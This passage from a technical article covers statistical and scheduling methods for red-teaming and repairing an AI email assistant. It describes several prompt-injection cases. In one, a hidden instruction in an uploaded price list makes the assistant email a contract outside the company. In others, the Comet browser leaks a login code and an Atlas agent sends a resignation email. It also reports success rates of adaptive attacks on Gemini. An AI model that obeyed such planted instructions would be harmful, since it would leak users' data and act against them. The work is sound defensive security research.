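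The company may need fewer attempts if it keeps the 5% level for a first check and retests any category that raises an alarm, with fresh attempts on both versions. If nothing has changed, only about one alarm in 20 will recur, which leaves roughly one false alarm every three years. But the company would miss more real changes, because two tests with 80% power both detect a change only 64% of the time.

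Testers create a similar problem if they check the results every day and stop as soon as the difference seems significant, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential tests allow repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a gambling game, and the same game also works for detecting a rise in the success rate.

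The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the rate has risen above 2.7%. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.05/0.027, or about 1.85, after each successful attack and by 0.95/0.973, or about 0.976, after each failure. The tester can check the total after every attempt and raise an alarm if it reaches $20. If the rate is still 2.7% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the tester, so the chance of ever reaching $20 and raising a false alarm is at most one in 20. Twenty successes in 400 attempts would turn the $1 into about $25, while 11 would leave about eight cents.

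If the rate has risen to 5%, this bet takes roughly 400 attempts on average to raise the alarm, compared with 1,100 per version. But the bet assumes the old rate is known exactly. Since the company has only an estimate, it should bet against a somewhat higher rate, which means the test needs more attempts. With ten categories, it would also need to wait for $200 in any one of them before raising the alarm, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

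### When the grader changes

All these calculations assume that somebody can tell whether an attack succeeded. If the grader recognises a share *s* of real successes and mistakes a share *f* of failures for successes, the measured rate is

$$sp+f(1-p)$$

Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the grader recognises 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The company then measures 2.8%. If a new grader wrongly counts 3.3% of failures instead, the company measures 5.0% and may blame the model update, although the assistant hasn't changed. More attempts would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

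Differences between graders can easily be this large. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader gave Llama 2 a higher rate (4.4%) than Llama 3 (1.9%), though chance could explain that gap. Another gave Llama 2 a lower rate (3.5%) than Llama 3 (7.7%), largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as harmful answers. A human reviewer found little difference, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

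The eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses, but 39 of the 48 successes that the reviewer identified were among the other 112. A company that checks its grader mainly on easy cases will therefore overestimate the grader's accuracy. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of three or more out of five as successes, one grader's scores gave a rate of 4.6%, but when they counted only fives, the rate was 1.3%.

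The definition of success can make an even bigger difference. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks in less common languages succeeded 96% of the time when the grader looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model assessed the answers. Many of the apparent successes against one model only translated the request back into English. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether harmful instructions would actually work, and reclassified between 22% and 51% of sampled successes as invalid on three of four benchmarks. Their grader still accepted 42% of a set of answers that models had deliberately made wrong. A company that wants to know about every failure to refuse may prefer a looser definition.

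Repeated attempts at a goal make a false positive more likely. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes and the testers make 50 attempts at each goal, about 39% of goals will appear to have been achieved even if no attack works. People should therefore check the attempt that supposedly achieved each goal.

To check the success rate itself, people should review a random sample that includes apparent failures. A panel that reviews only apparent successes, as Franco's did, can't find the successes that the grader missed. Suppose the grader reports a rate of 5%, and a check of 500 random responses finds 12 false successes and two missed successes. The company can subtract 2.4 percentage points and add 0.4, for a corrected rate of 3%. With so few errors, though, the correction is uncertain.

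Li and colleagues built a similar correction into their sequential method and tried it on recorded sessions of coding agents. The method needed trusted labels for 896 sessions on average, compared with 3,045 when every session had one. But it had to go through 8,943 sessions to reach the same guarantee, so it saves money only if running the agent costs much less than checking its work.

### When to stop looking for new attacks

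Testers looking for new kinds of attack need a different reason to stop. The discovery curve from bug bounties shows that finds become rarer, but not how many remain. The time since the last discovery is also a poor guide. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) showed this with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software. The fuzzer searched for new paths through the code of an image library. After 12 hours, it had found nothing new for about 18 minutes. After 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, although discovery had slowed about tenfold in the meantime.

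Böhme borrowed a better method from ecologists, who need to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of species seen exactly once, *f*₁, and the total number of animals caught, *n*:

$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In fuzzing, paths correspond to species and inputs to the animals observed. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated rate of finding new paths was about one per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimated rate had fallen to about one per 1.3 million.

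Suppose the company's testers have made 200 successful attacks and sorted them into families of technique, and 12 of the attacks are the only ones in their families. The chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new family is then about 12/200, or 6%. This is because, if one of the 200 attacks were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that none of the other 199 belonged to its family. If 2% of attempts succeed, the testers can expect to find a new family about once in 830 attempts, and the company can decide whether that is worth the money.

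A related formula estimates the total number of families by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₂ is the number of families seen exactly twice. If the testers have found 40 families, 12 of them once and eight of them twice, the estimate is that about nine remain. Such estimates tend to be too low, and they cover only what these testers could find with their present methods. Both estimates also depend on how finely the company divides attacks into families, so it should settle the definitions before it counts.

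The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every attack is an independent draw from an unchanging source. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption whenever they learn from a result. A tester who finds a trick that works will usually try it again. If the testers had reused each of the 12 rare techniques once, no family would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have dropped to zero even if nobody had searched for new families. Attackers also use early discoveries to reach harder ones, so the chance of finding a particular flaw can rise during a campaign.

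In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that build on their own discoveries, although Böhme's early results had been encouraging even for a fuzzer of this kind. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that the results of their adaptive attacks on language models don't estimate failure rates in real use.

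The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which one unusual test reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. Counting each piece separately makes it look as though the next test will reach about ten more. They instead count the tests that contain something seen only once. In their example, three out of 100 tests do, so they estimate a 3% chance that the next test will find anything new. In the same way, an email that combines three new techniques should count as one discovery.

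The company can avoid much of the trouble with adaptive attackers by treating each tester's whole campaign as one sample. Suppose ten testers of similar skill work without sharing notes, and 12 families are each found by only one tester. An eleventh such tester would add about 12/10, or 1.2, new families on average. Testers can adapt freely within their own campaigns, because the calculation only requires the campaigns to be independent of each other. The calculation doesn't predict what a much better tester or a newer attacking model would find.

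With only ten campaigns, the estimate is rough, and a firm guarantee takes much more data. Li and colleagues needed the 3,045 labelled sessions from their coding agents just to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. They also warn that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a very rare one could do unlimited damage.

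## Fixing a flaw and retesting the fix

Suppose one of the company's new testers poses as a supplier, hides an instruction in a price list, and uploads the file to the document store. When an employee asks the email assistant to compare prices, the assistant retrieves the file and emails a rival supplier's contract to an outside address. The company now has to fix the flaw and test whether the fix works.

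### From a report to a repair

To reproduce the attack, the company first runs it 50 times on a copy of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, filters and documents. The assistant sends the contract 12 times, a success rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 37%. Even if all 50 attempts had failed, the company should have kept the report open, because the attack might work only occasionally.

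Next, the company rates the flaw's severity by how much harm the attack does, who could carry it out, how often it works and whether anyone can undo the damage. It rates this one high because any supplier can upload a file and nobody can recall the email. Whoever found the flaw shouldn't set the rating. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reported that the project classed 36 of a batch of 45 AI-generated findings as ordinary bugs and confirmed only 11% as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026). The rating also determines how quickly the company must fix the flaw. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would bring its next release forward by a few weeks because of one particularly serious flaw.

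The company then looks for the weakness behind the attack by changing one thing at a time, such as the wording, the language, the file type or the route into the system. Many wordings work from the document store, but the same instructions fail by email because the filter checks incoming messages and nobody connected it to the store. These variants therefore belong to one finding. Good records make the weakness easier to find. *FORK* (2026), a study in which a guardrail and an attacker improve in turns, records the guardrail's decisions and reasons, which makes it possible to trace a breach to the decision or message that allowed it.

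The company has four main kinds of repair to choose from:

| Repair | What it would mean here | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Screen files in the store for hidden instructions | Quick to install and to remove | Attackers can reword, and genuine files may fail |
| Instruction | Warn the model about private data after each retrieved file | Costs almost nothing to try | The model may ignore it, or refuse legitimate requests |
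| Permission | Ask the employee before sending anything to a new address | Doesn't depend on the attack's wording | Slows staff down, and they may approve without reading |
| Retraining | Train the model on this attack and similar ones | May also protect functions outside the training | Slow, can change other behaviour, and needs a model the company can train |

For a flaw this serious, the company connects the filter to the store the same day and adds the permission step soon after. The company should test the filter with the permission step switched off. Otherwise, the permission step could stop every attack and hide that the filter stops none.

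### Three checks on a repair

A repair has worked if the original attack fails, fresh variants of it fail, and ordinary requests still succeed.

One failed replay isn't enough to pass the first check. An attack that worked 24% of the time has to fail 11 times in a row before chance is an unlikely explanation, by the calculation behind the rule of three. A developer who replays the price list five times and sees it fail each time has learned little, because the unrepaired assistant would resist all five about a quarter of the time. The true rate could be as low as 14%, so 20 replays would be safer. An attack that worked 2% of the time would need 149 failures in a row.

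A repair that stops only the original attack is probably the most common false success. The developers already have that attack, so replaying it takes no new ideas, and almost any repair will pass, even a blocklist that contains one sentence from the price list.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In a demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and it followed instructions hidden in a comment and gave the attacker the user's email address and a one-time login code. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity installed a first fix within two days, but a retest on July 28 showed that it was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be repaired. After Brave published the details a week later, further tests showed that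 Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

Retesting a fix with only old attacks can greatly overstate the improvement, as Google DeepMind found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, then tested both Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. But when an automated attacker developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test involving calendar events. The two tests covered different tools, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% is only approximate.

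A language model can write the fresh variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed that such variants are useful for building a repair. They took one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak and had a model write 1,000 variants per type. They used these to train or adjust five kinds of defence, then tested each defence on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions. One altered version, for example, replaced a simple letter-shifting cipher with Morse code.

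The best defence was a filter retrained on the variants. Averaged over three models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same types and by 93.6% on the altered versions. Without the variants, the same filter let through about 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with 1.3% with all of them. Rules that matched text patterns also did well on the same types but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

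Developers can't use the same variants to build a repair and to test it. Splitting the variants at random could still put two rewordings of one idea in different sets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter from Astroware AI, avoids this by keeping all variants of a concept together, including disguises and translations. A company could write 200 variants based on 20 ideas, then give its developers the variants from ten ideas and its testers the rest. An adaptive attacker should also test the repair, since the testers' variants don't change in response to the repair.

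The third check is necessary because an assistant that refuses everything passes the other two. *FORK* scores its guardrail on a separate stream of ordinary requests for this reason. *RvB* (2026), another system that alternates attacks and repairs, ends each round with harmless queries. An early version of the HaloGuard filter learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a warning sign because its developers had translated only harmful examples into other languages. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

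The most useful ordinary requests resemble the attack. The company can remove the hidden instruction from each hostile price list and check that the assistant still uses the file. It should also include genuine files that ask the reader to do something, such as send orders to a new address. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) used similar pairs to test a filter that reads a model's answers. Each pair combined one question with two answers, one safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The filter's first version flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, which suggests it was judging the question and largely ignoring the answer.

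Once the repair passes all three checks, the original attack goes into the suite's working set and some of the testers' variants go into the private set. The company also needs to rerun the rest of the suite, because a repair changes the system.

### Attacking and repairing on a schedule

Some developers repeat this process continuously. HaloGuard runs on a seven-day cycle. For four days, anyone can attack an AI agent protected by the current filter. For the next three, the developers sort the successful attacks and retrain the filter. Attackers then test the retrained filter the following week. If attacks arrive evenly over the four days and the new version is ready on time, the average time between a successful attack and a repair is five days.

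The organisers discard near-duplicates and pay more for better and newer attacks. They also plant false passwords and other secrets in the agent's environment. They count a theft only if a planted secret appears word for word in the response, because a model acting as judge might accept an invented password that looked real.

HaloGuard 2.0 added the answer filter, and the organisers now assign each successful attack to the filter that should have stopped it. If the request was recognisably harmful, the attack becomes training data for the request filter. Otherwise it trains the answer filter, along with a safe answer to the same request. Neither filter would have protected the company's document store, because HaloGuard doesn't check retrieved files for hidden instructions.

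Astroware AI hasn't yet shown that the weekly cycle makes its filters stronger. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves plotting resistance across successive versions to future work. Lenin and colleagues did measure a gain on six English benchmarks, where the new filter's F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed harm and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 83.6. But this gain followed a separate round of training on 106,043 examples, so it is weak evidence about whether weekly attacks help.

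OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a browser agent. An automated attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises its attempt several times. The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. In one case, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

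OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work. It also uses them to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions, so some repairs don't have to wait for a new model. The company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users but gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Google DeepMind published better measurements. It had run its automated attacks on successive Gemini versions since early 2024 and found that general improvements in ability didn't bring similar improvements in resistance. For Gemini 2.5, it therefore generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the attack, and trained the model on the result. The training included an email function but no calendar function. Its researchers then ran three kinds of adaptive attack on both functions:

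| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, which also writes ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The training almost eliminated attacks that used random-looking text, but it barely affected tree search on the calendar function. Adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information helped much more there, and tree search then succeeded 6.2% of the time. With the same warning, it had succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, so the warning seems to account for most of the reduction.

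The warning isn't a complete solution, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information. Google DeepMind also suspects that the warning works better in these simple tests, where the attacker needs only one action, than it would against longer attacks. But the result is a good reason to try a simple fix before one that takes more work, and to measure each separately.

Developers measured all these gains in tests of their own defences. Peng and colleagues also assume that somebody notices a successful attack soon enough to respond. They warn against relying on rapid repair alone where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

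### Repairs that spoil tests or reopen flaws

Developers can spoil a test without copying any of its questions. Lenin and colleagues created new training examples for the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, using the filter's failures on a benchmark as starting points. Its F1 score on the same benchmark then rose from 64.9 to 83.1. Much of that gain may be real, but the training targeted the filter's failures on that benchmark, so the filter would probably improve less on a test that hadn't influenced its training. Google DeepMind was more careful with Gemini 2.5, using separate tools, conversations and private data for training and testing. But it used the same three attack methods in both, so the results can't show how well Gemini 2.5 resists a different method.

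Retraining can also make a system lose its ability to stop older attacks. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), a study of network defences, mixes old attacks into every training batch to prevent this. Half of each batch is normal data, 20% is newly discovered attacks, 10% is variations on those, and 20% is a random sample of all earlier attacks. A company that retrains a filter could do the same with its archive of repaired flaws, as long as it withholds some for testing.

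Sometimes correcting a flaw makes a system worse in another way, and more training data won't fix that. In an earlier round of work on HaloGuard 2.0, the fully corrected filter detected 72.6% of answers that turned harmful partway through, but its F1 score was 76.3. Averaging it with the uncorrected filter raised the F1 score to 81.0 but cut detection of those answers to 47.6%. Lenin and colleagues released an averaged version, but they acknowledge that an operator who cares most about catching harm early may prefer a version closer to the corrected filter.

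### When reports arrive faster than repairs

AI has made reports much easier to write, but people still have to review many of the findings. This caused problems for software bounty programmes in 2025 and 2026. In early 2026, the curl project closed its paid bounty after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its programme in April.

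The curl maintainers remained overloaded even after the quality of reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that worthless reports were no longer a problem and that about 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. But reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. By May, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026), curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. That works out to about one real vulnerability and six or more other reports a week, and Stenberg says each report now runs to hundreds of lines. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover.

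Larger organisations had trouble too. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, because the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had shifted, according to its statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used software project, lost its funding for rewards as a result but still accepts reports. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, described a serious flaw that went unnoticed among machine-written reports. In October, Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, covered a freeze on Google's bounty for open-source software. The same month, Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimated that useful and useless reports had both increased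 about tenfold, and argued that review queues designed never to miss anything were failing under the volume.

The company could face the same overload without running a bounty, because its own automated attacker might produce 300 successful attacks overnight. It can check most of them automatically by putting an invented contract with a unique code in the test copy of the assistant, running each attack 20 times, and passing an attack to a reviewer only if the code reaches an outside address. This check would miss attacks that work very rarely and those that leak a paraphrase without the code, so somebody should review a sample of the rejected attacks. A program can then sort the attacks that passed into groups by route and technique, and the reviewer can start with one from each group.

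Automatic checking doesn't make repairs faster. If testers find eight distinct flaws a week and developers can repair and retest five, the backlog grows by three a week, or about 150 a year. More testing would then mostly lengthen the list of known flaws, and the company would do better to spend the money on repairs.

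## Setting the interval and dividing the budget

A company that can repair flaws as fast as its testers find them still has to decide how often to test. Engineers face the same decision with equipment that stands idle until an emergency. A hospital's standby generator, for example, can fail without anyone noticing until the mains power goes off, so someone has to start it now and then, and each check costs money. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan set out the standard way to choose the interval between checks in a 1965 book on reliability. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, summarises their results and later ones.

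### A formula for the interval

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *r*, the number of new flaws that appear in a year
- *h*, the cost of leaving one flaw open for a year
- *c*, the cost of one test
- *d*, the probability that one test finds a given flaw

Suppose the company tests every *T* years. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for the next test. If that test misses it, the flaw waits another full interval for another chance. Finding it takes 1/*d* tests on average. Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, give a more general formula that reduces to this one when inspections raise no false alarms and can continue indefinitely. The first test comes after half an interval and each of the others adds a whole one, so the mean exposure time is

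$$\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac{1}{d}-1\right)=T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The company pays for 1/*T* tests a year, and *r* flaws a year each stay open for that long. The yearly cost is therefore

$$C(T)=\frac{c}{T}+r\,h\,T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A longer interval saves money on tests and adds to the cost of exposure. The total is lowest where a small increase in *T* saves exactly as much as it adds, which is where the derivative is zero:

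$$-\frac{c}{T^2}+r\,h\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{c}{r\,h\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

At this interval, the company spends as much on tests as it loses through flaws it hasn't found yet.

If a test never misses, the formula becomes √(2*c*/(*rh*)), the formula in *Inspection Policies*. It is only approximate for a generator, because a failed generator can't fail again until somebody repairs it. It is exact for an email assistant if the formula's assumptions hold, because flaws in the assistant can pile up. A shop can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with *c* as the cost of placing an order and *h* as the cost of storing the goods.

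### An example with assumed values

Suppose attackers would find and use each open flaw in the assistant twice a year on average, and each incident would cost the company $500,000. Then *h* is $1 million per flaw per year. Berrade and colleagues price a failed safety system the same way, multiplying the cost of an emergency it doesn't handle by how often emergencies happen.

Some flaws are old ones that return after a change, and the fixed suite already has attacks for them. Others are new, and in this example only a human campaign can find them. All the inputs in the table are assumptions, although $40,000 would buy about 290 hours of expert work at the $139 an hour that *Render Before Reading* paid.

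| | Returning flaws, fixed suite | Novel flaws, human campaign |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws per year, *r* | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Cost of a test, *c* | $500 | $40,000 |
| Detection probability, *d* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Best interval, *T* | 7 days | 53 days |
| Yearly cost of tests | $27,000 | $273,000 |
| Yearly cost of exposure | $27,000 | $273,000 |

For the suite, 1/0.9 − 1/2 is 0.611, so *T* is the square root of 500/(2.4 × 1,000,000 × 0.611), or 0.0185 years. Together, the two kinds of test and the remaining exposure cost about $600,000 a year.

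If the company instead held one human campaign a year, and the testers also ran the fixed suite during it, the tests would cost only $40,500, but exposure would cost $3.3 million. An average of 3.3 flaws would be open at any time, compared with 0.3 under the more frequent schedule.

If the company has less than $300,000 a year for tests, it should lengthen both intervals by the same factor, because an extra dollar then still saves as much on one kind of test as on the other. With $100,000, it would triple both intervals, running the suite every 20 days and a campaign every 160 days. Exposure would then cost about $900,000. Even with only the $40,500 that the annual test cost, the company could cut the cost of exposure from $3.3 million to $2.2 million by running a campaign every 13 months and the suite every seven weeks.

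The formula counts exposure only until a test finds the flaw. If repairs take another two weeks, the four flaws a year add about $153,000, no matter how often the company tests. The weekly suite finds a returning flaw after only four days on average, so for these flaws faster repairs would save more than more frequent tests.

### How accurate the inputs need to be

Nobody knows *h* precisely. Fortunately the square root makes the interval fairly insensitive to mistakes, and a fourfold error in *h* only halves or doubles *T*. The penalty for using the wrong interval is also small. If the company tests at *k* times the best interval, its total cost rises by a factor of

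$$\frac{1}{2}\left(k+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With *k* at 2 or at 1/2, the company pays 25% more than the minimum.

The company can estimate *d* by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the assistant. If testers find six out of ten, the true detection probability could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the best interval between campaigns would vary only from 32 to 72 days. The company can estimate *r* from its own records of how many flaws it finds in a year.

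Larger errors in *h* matter more. For rare disasters, a company's estimate of *h* can be wrong by a factor of 100. *T* is then wrong by a factor of ten, and the company pays about five times the minimum.

### When testing more often doesn't help

According to the formula, a company with a less reliable test should run it more often. That makes sense only if each run is a new chance to find the flaw. A suite without attacks on the document store will miss a flaw there however often it runs, because *d* is zero for that flaw.

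In the example, the human campaign finds 60% of novel flaws on average. That could mean it has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, or that it always finds the same six out of ten and misses the other four because nobody on the team would think of them. In the second case, the best interval nearly doubles, from 53 days to 105, because repeating the campaign won't find the flaws the team can't think of. The company would then spend about $135,000 less a year on campaigns and could put the savings toward testers who work differently. To find out which case applies, it can give the same planted weaknesses to two successive teams. If both miss the same ones, more campaigns of that kind will probably miss them too.

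When inspections are very unreliable, it may be cheaper not to depend on them. In two numerical examples from Berrade and colleagues, where an inspection missed 80% or 90% of failures, the cheapest policy was to replace the part on a set date without waiting for an inspection to find a fault. The company can't replace a language model with one that is certain to be sound, but it can similarly protect against flaws nobody has found by removing a permission the assistant rarely needs.

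Berrade and colleagues also show that frequent inspections can do harm. More inspections bring more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead an engineer to replace a strong part with a weak one. A false alarm about the assistant could likewise lead developers to change a filter that was working.

### Testing when flaws are likely to appear

So far the calculation has assumed that flaws appear at a steady rate, but many arrive with updates. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* handles uneven risk by letting the number of tests per year vary over time. *Inspection Policies* gives the resulting rule under the name of Keller's method. With the detection probability added, the best number of tests per year at time *t* is

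$$n(t)=\sqrt{\frac{r(t)\,h\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}{c}}$$

If flaws appear nine times as fast in the month after a new model version, the company should test three times as often that month.

The company can do even better when it controls the date of the update. Suppose all 2.4 returning flaws a year arrive with 12 monthly updates, and the company runs its suite just before each one goes live. The suite catches 90% of the flaws before they reach users, and the rest remain until the next run a month later. The total cost is about $28,000 a year, with $6,000 for the 12 runs and about $22,000 for exposure. Running the suite roughly every week, or 54 times a year, without regard to the updates costs $54,000 in total.

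It still needs some tests between updates, because the provider may change the model without notice and attackers may invent something new.

### Whether to keep the dates secret

People, unlike flaws, can time their actions around a test schedule. A development team that expects testers on March 1 may hold back a risky change until March 2. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s, model this behaviour. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys other uses, including auditing and environmental surveillance.

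*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers a state that may secretly break a treaty. Inspectors are certain to find any violation at the end of the year, and they can make one extra inspection before then. The violator wants to go undetected for as long as possible. Suppose the extra inspection never misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

If the violator can see the inspectors come and go, the inspectors' best choice is a fixed date in the middle of the year. A violator who starts on January 1 gets six months undetected, and so does one who waits for the inspectors to leave. Choosing the date at random wouldn't help, because the violator can wait to see when the inspection happens. If the violator can't see the inspection, the inspectors should draw a date at random from the first 63% of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. The violator then expects to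 go undetected for only 1/*e* of a year, about 4.4 months.

Outsiders can't normally see a retest because it runs on a private copy, so random dates should help a little against them, though an attacker who already has a working attack has little reason to wait. The company's developers are more likely to notice a test coming, so the company should tell as few of them as possible.

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied a longer contest, in which an attacker and a defender can each pay to seize a shared resource, such as a password, at any time. Neither knows who controls it until making a move. Regular moves serve the defender badly if the attacker can learn when the last one happened, because the attacker can strike just afterwards and keep control for most of the interval. If the defender's next move is equally likely on any day, the attacker gains nothing from knowing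 the last one. A fixed wait followed by a random one worked better still in experiments.

Regular dates are sometimes a reasonable choice. Van Dijk and colleagues found that when neither side gets any feedback, regular moves from a random starting date beat the random intervals they considered with the same average length. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) found that when both sides have limited resources, regular defence can be a best response even to an attacker who sees every move.

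Random dates also increase the average delay between a flaw appearing and the next campaign, because a flaw is more likely to appear in a long gap than in a short one. If campaigns run exactly every 53 days, the delay averages 26.5 days. If the gaps are completely random and average 53 days, the delay averages 53 days. With a fixed wait of 40 days followed by a random wait averaging 13, it averages about 28 days, so the company can make its dates hard to predict while adding less than two days to the average delay.

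A move in *FlipIt* always restores the defender's control, as changing a stolen password might, whereas a test only looks for a problem. In *Are We Compromised?*, Pham and Cid (2012) let the players check who has control before they pay to take it back. They found that checking first is always worthwhile if it costs at most a quarter as much as a reset. If replacing every password the assistant uses would cost $8,000, the company should first check for signs of a break-in whenever a check costs $2,000 or less. Such a check looks for an attacker who is already inside, so it doesn't replace a retest.

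### A schedule with four layers

The example left out automated adaptive attackers. Suppose they can find 1.0 of the 1.6 novel flaws a year, at $2,000 a run and with a detection probability of 0.7, while the other 0.6 still need people. The best interval is then 17 days for the automated attacks and 87 days for the human campaigns. The total yearly cost, including the fixed suite, falls from about $600,000 to $475,000, because people no longer spend expensive hours on flaws a program can find. These numbers are assumptions too, but any company whose automated attacks are cheap and reasonably good should see a similar shift.

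With a standing bounty, which needs no interval, the schedule for the email assistant has four layers:

| Layer | When | What data support | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Before every change, and weekly | Minor updates can weaken a model, and providers sometimes change models silently | The weekly run |
| Automated adaptive attacks | About every two weeks, and before each new model or tool | They find many failures that stored attacks miss, as Zhang and colleagues and others measured | The two weeks |
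| Human campaign | At each major version, and at least every four months | Discoveries in software bounties surge after a launch | The four months, and how much people find that programs miss |
| Bounty | Always open, with higher rewards after a major version | Higher pay brought Google more high-value bugs | The size of the rewards |

Several guides recommend parts of this schedule but give no data on how often to test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a frozen suite whenever the model, prompt templates, document ranking or much of the document collection changes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends including automated attacks in the software release process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends automated attacks followed by testing by human experts, who look especially for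 multi-step attacks. It also recommends reviewing tool calls and changes to the agent's memory as well as its final answers.

The *Guide* would turn every attack that testers discover into a regression test and require each new version to pass all of them before release. This is too strict for a suite that includes attacks that work only some of the time. If an attack works 5% of the time against the current assistant and 3% against the new one, the new version fails the test although it is safer. A better rule would block a release when the success rate rises by more than a set amount, or when an attack on a repaired flaw works again.

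### Three different systems

A small travel agency's website has a chatbot built on a hosted model. The chatbot answers questions from public help pages and can't make bookings or see customer records, so an open flaw might cost the agency only $20,000 a year. If returning flaws appear as often as in the earlier example and a small suite costs $50 to run and check, the agency should run it about every 15 days and before each change the agency itself makes. The agency could follow *Test Before You Deploy*, which recommends writing down what the model may do, testing each area of risk separately and blocking any update that falls below a set standard. In the paper's exploratory tests, targeted checks like these found declines that overall scores didn't show.

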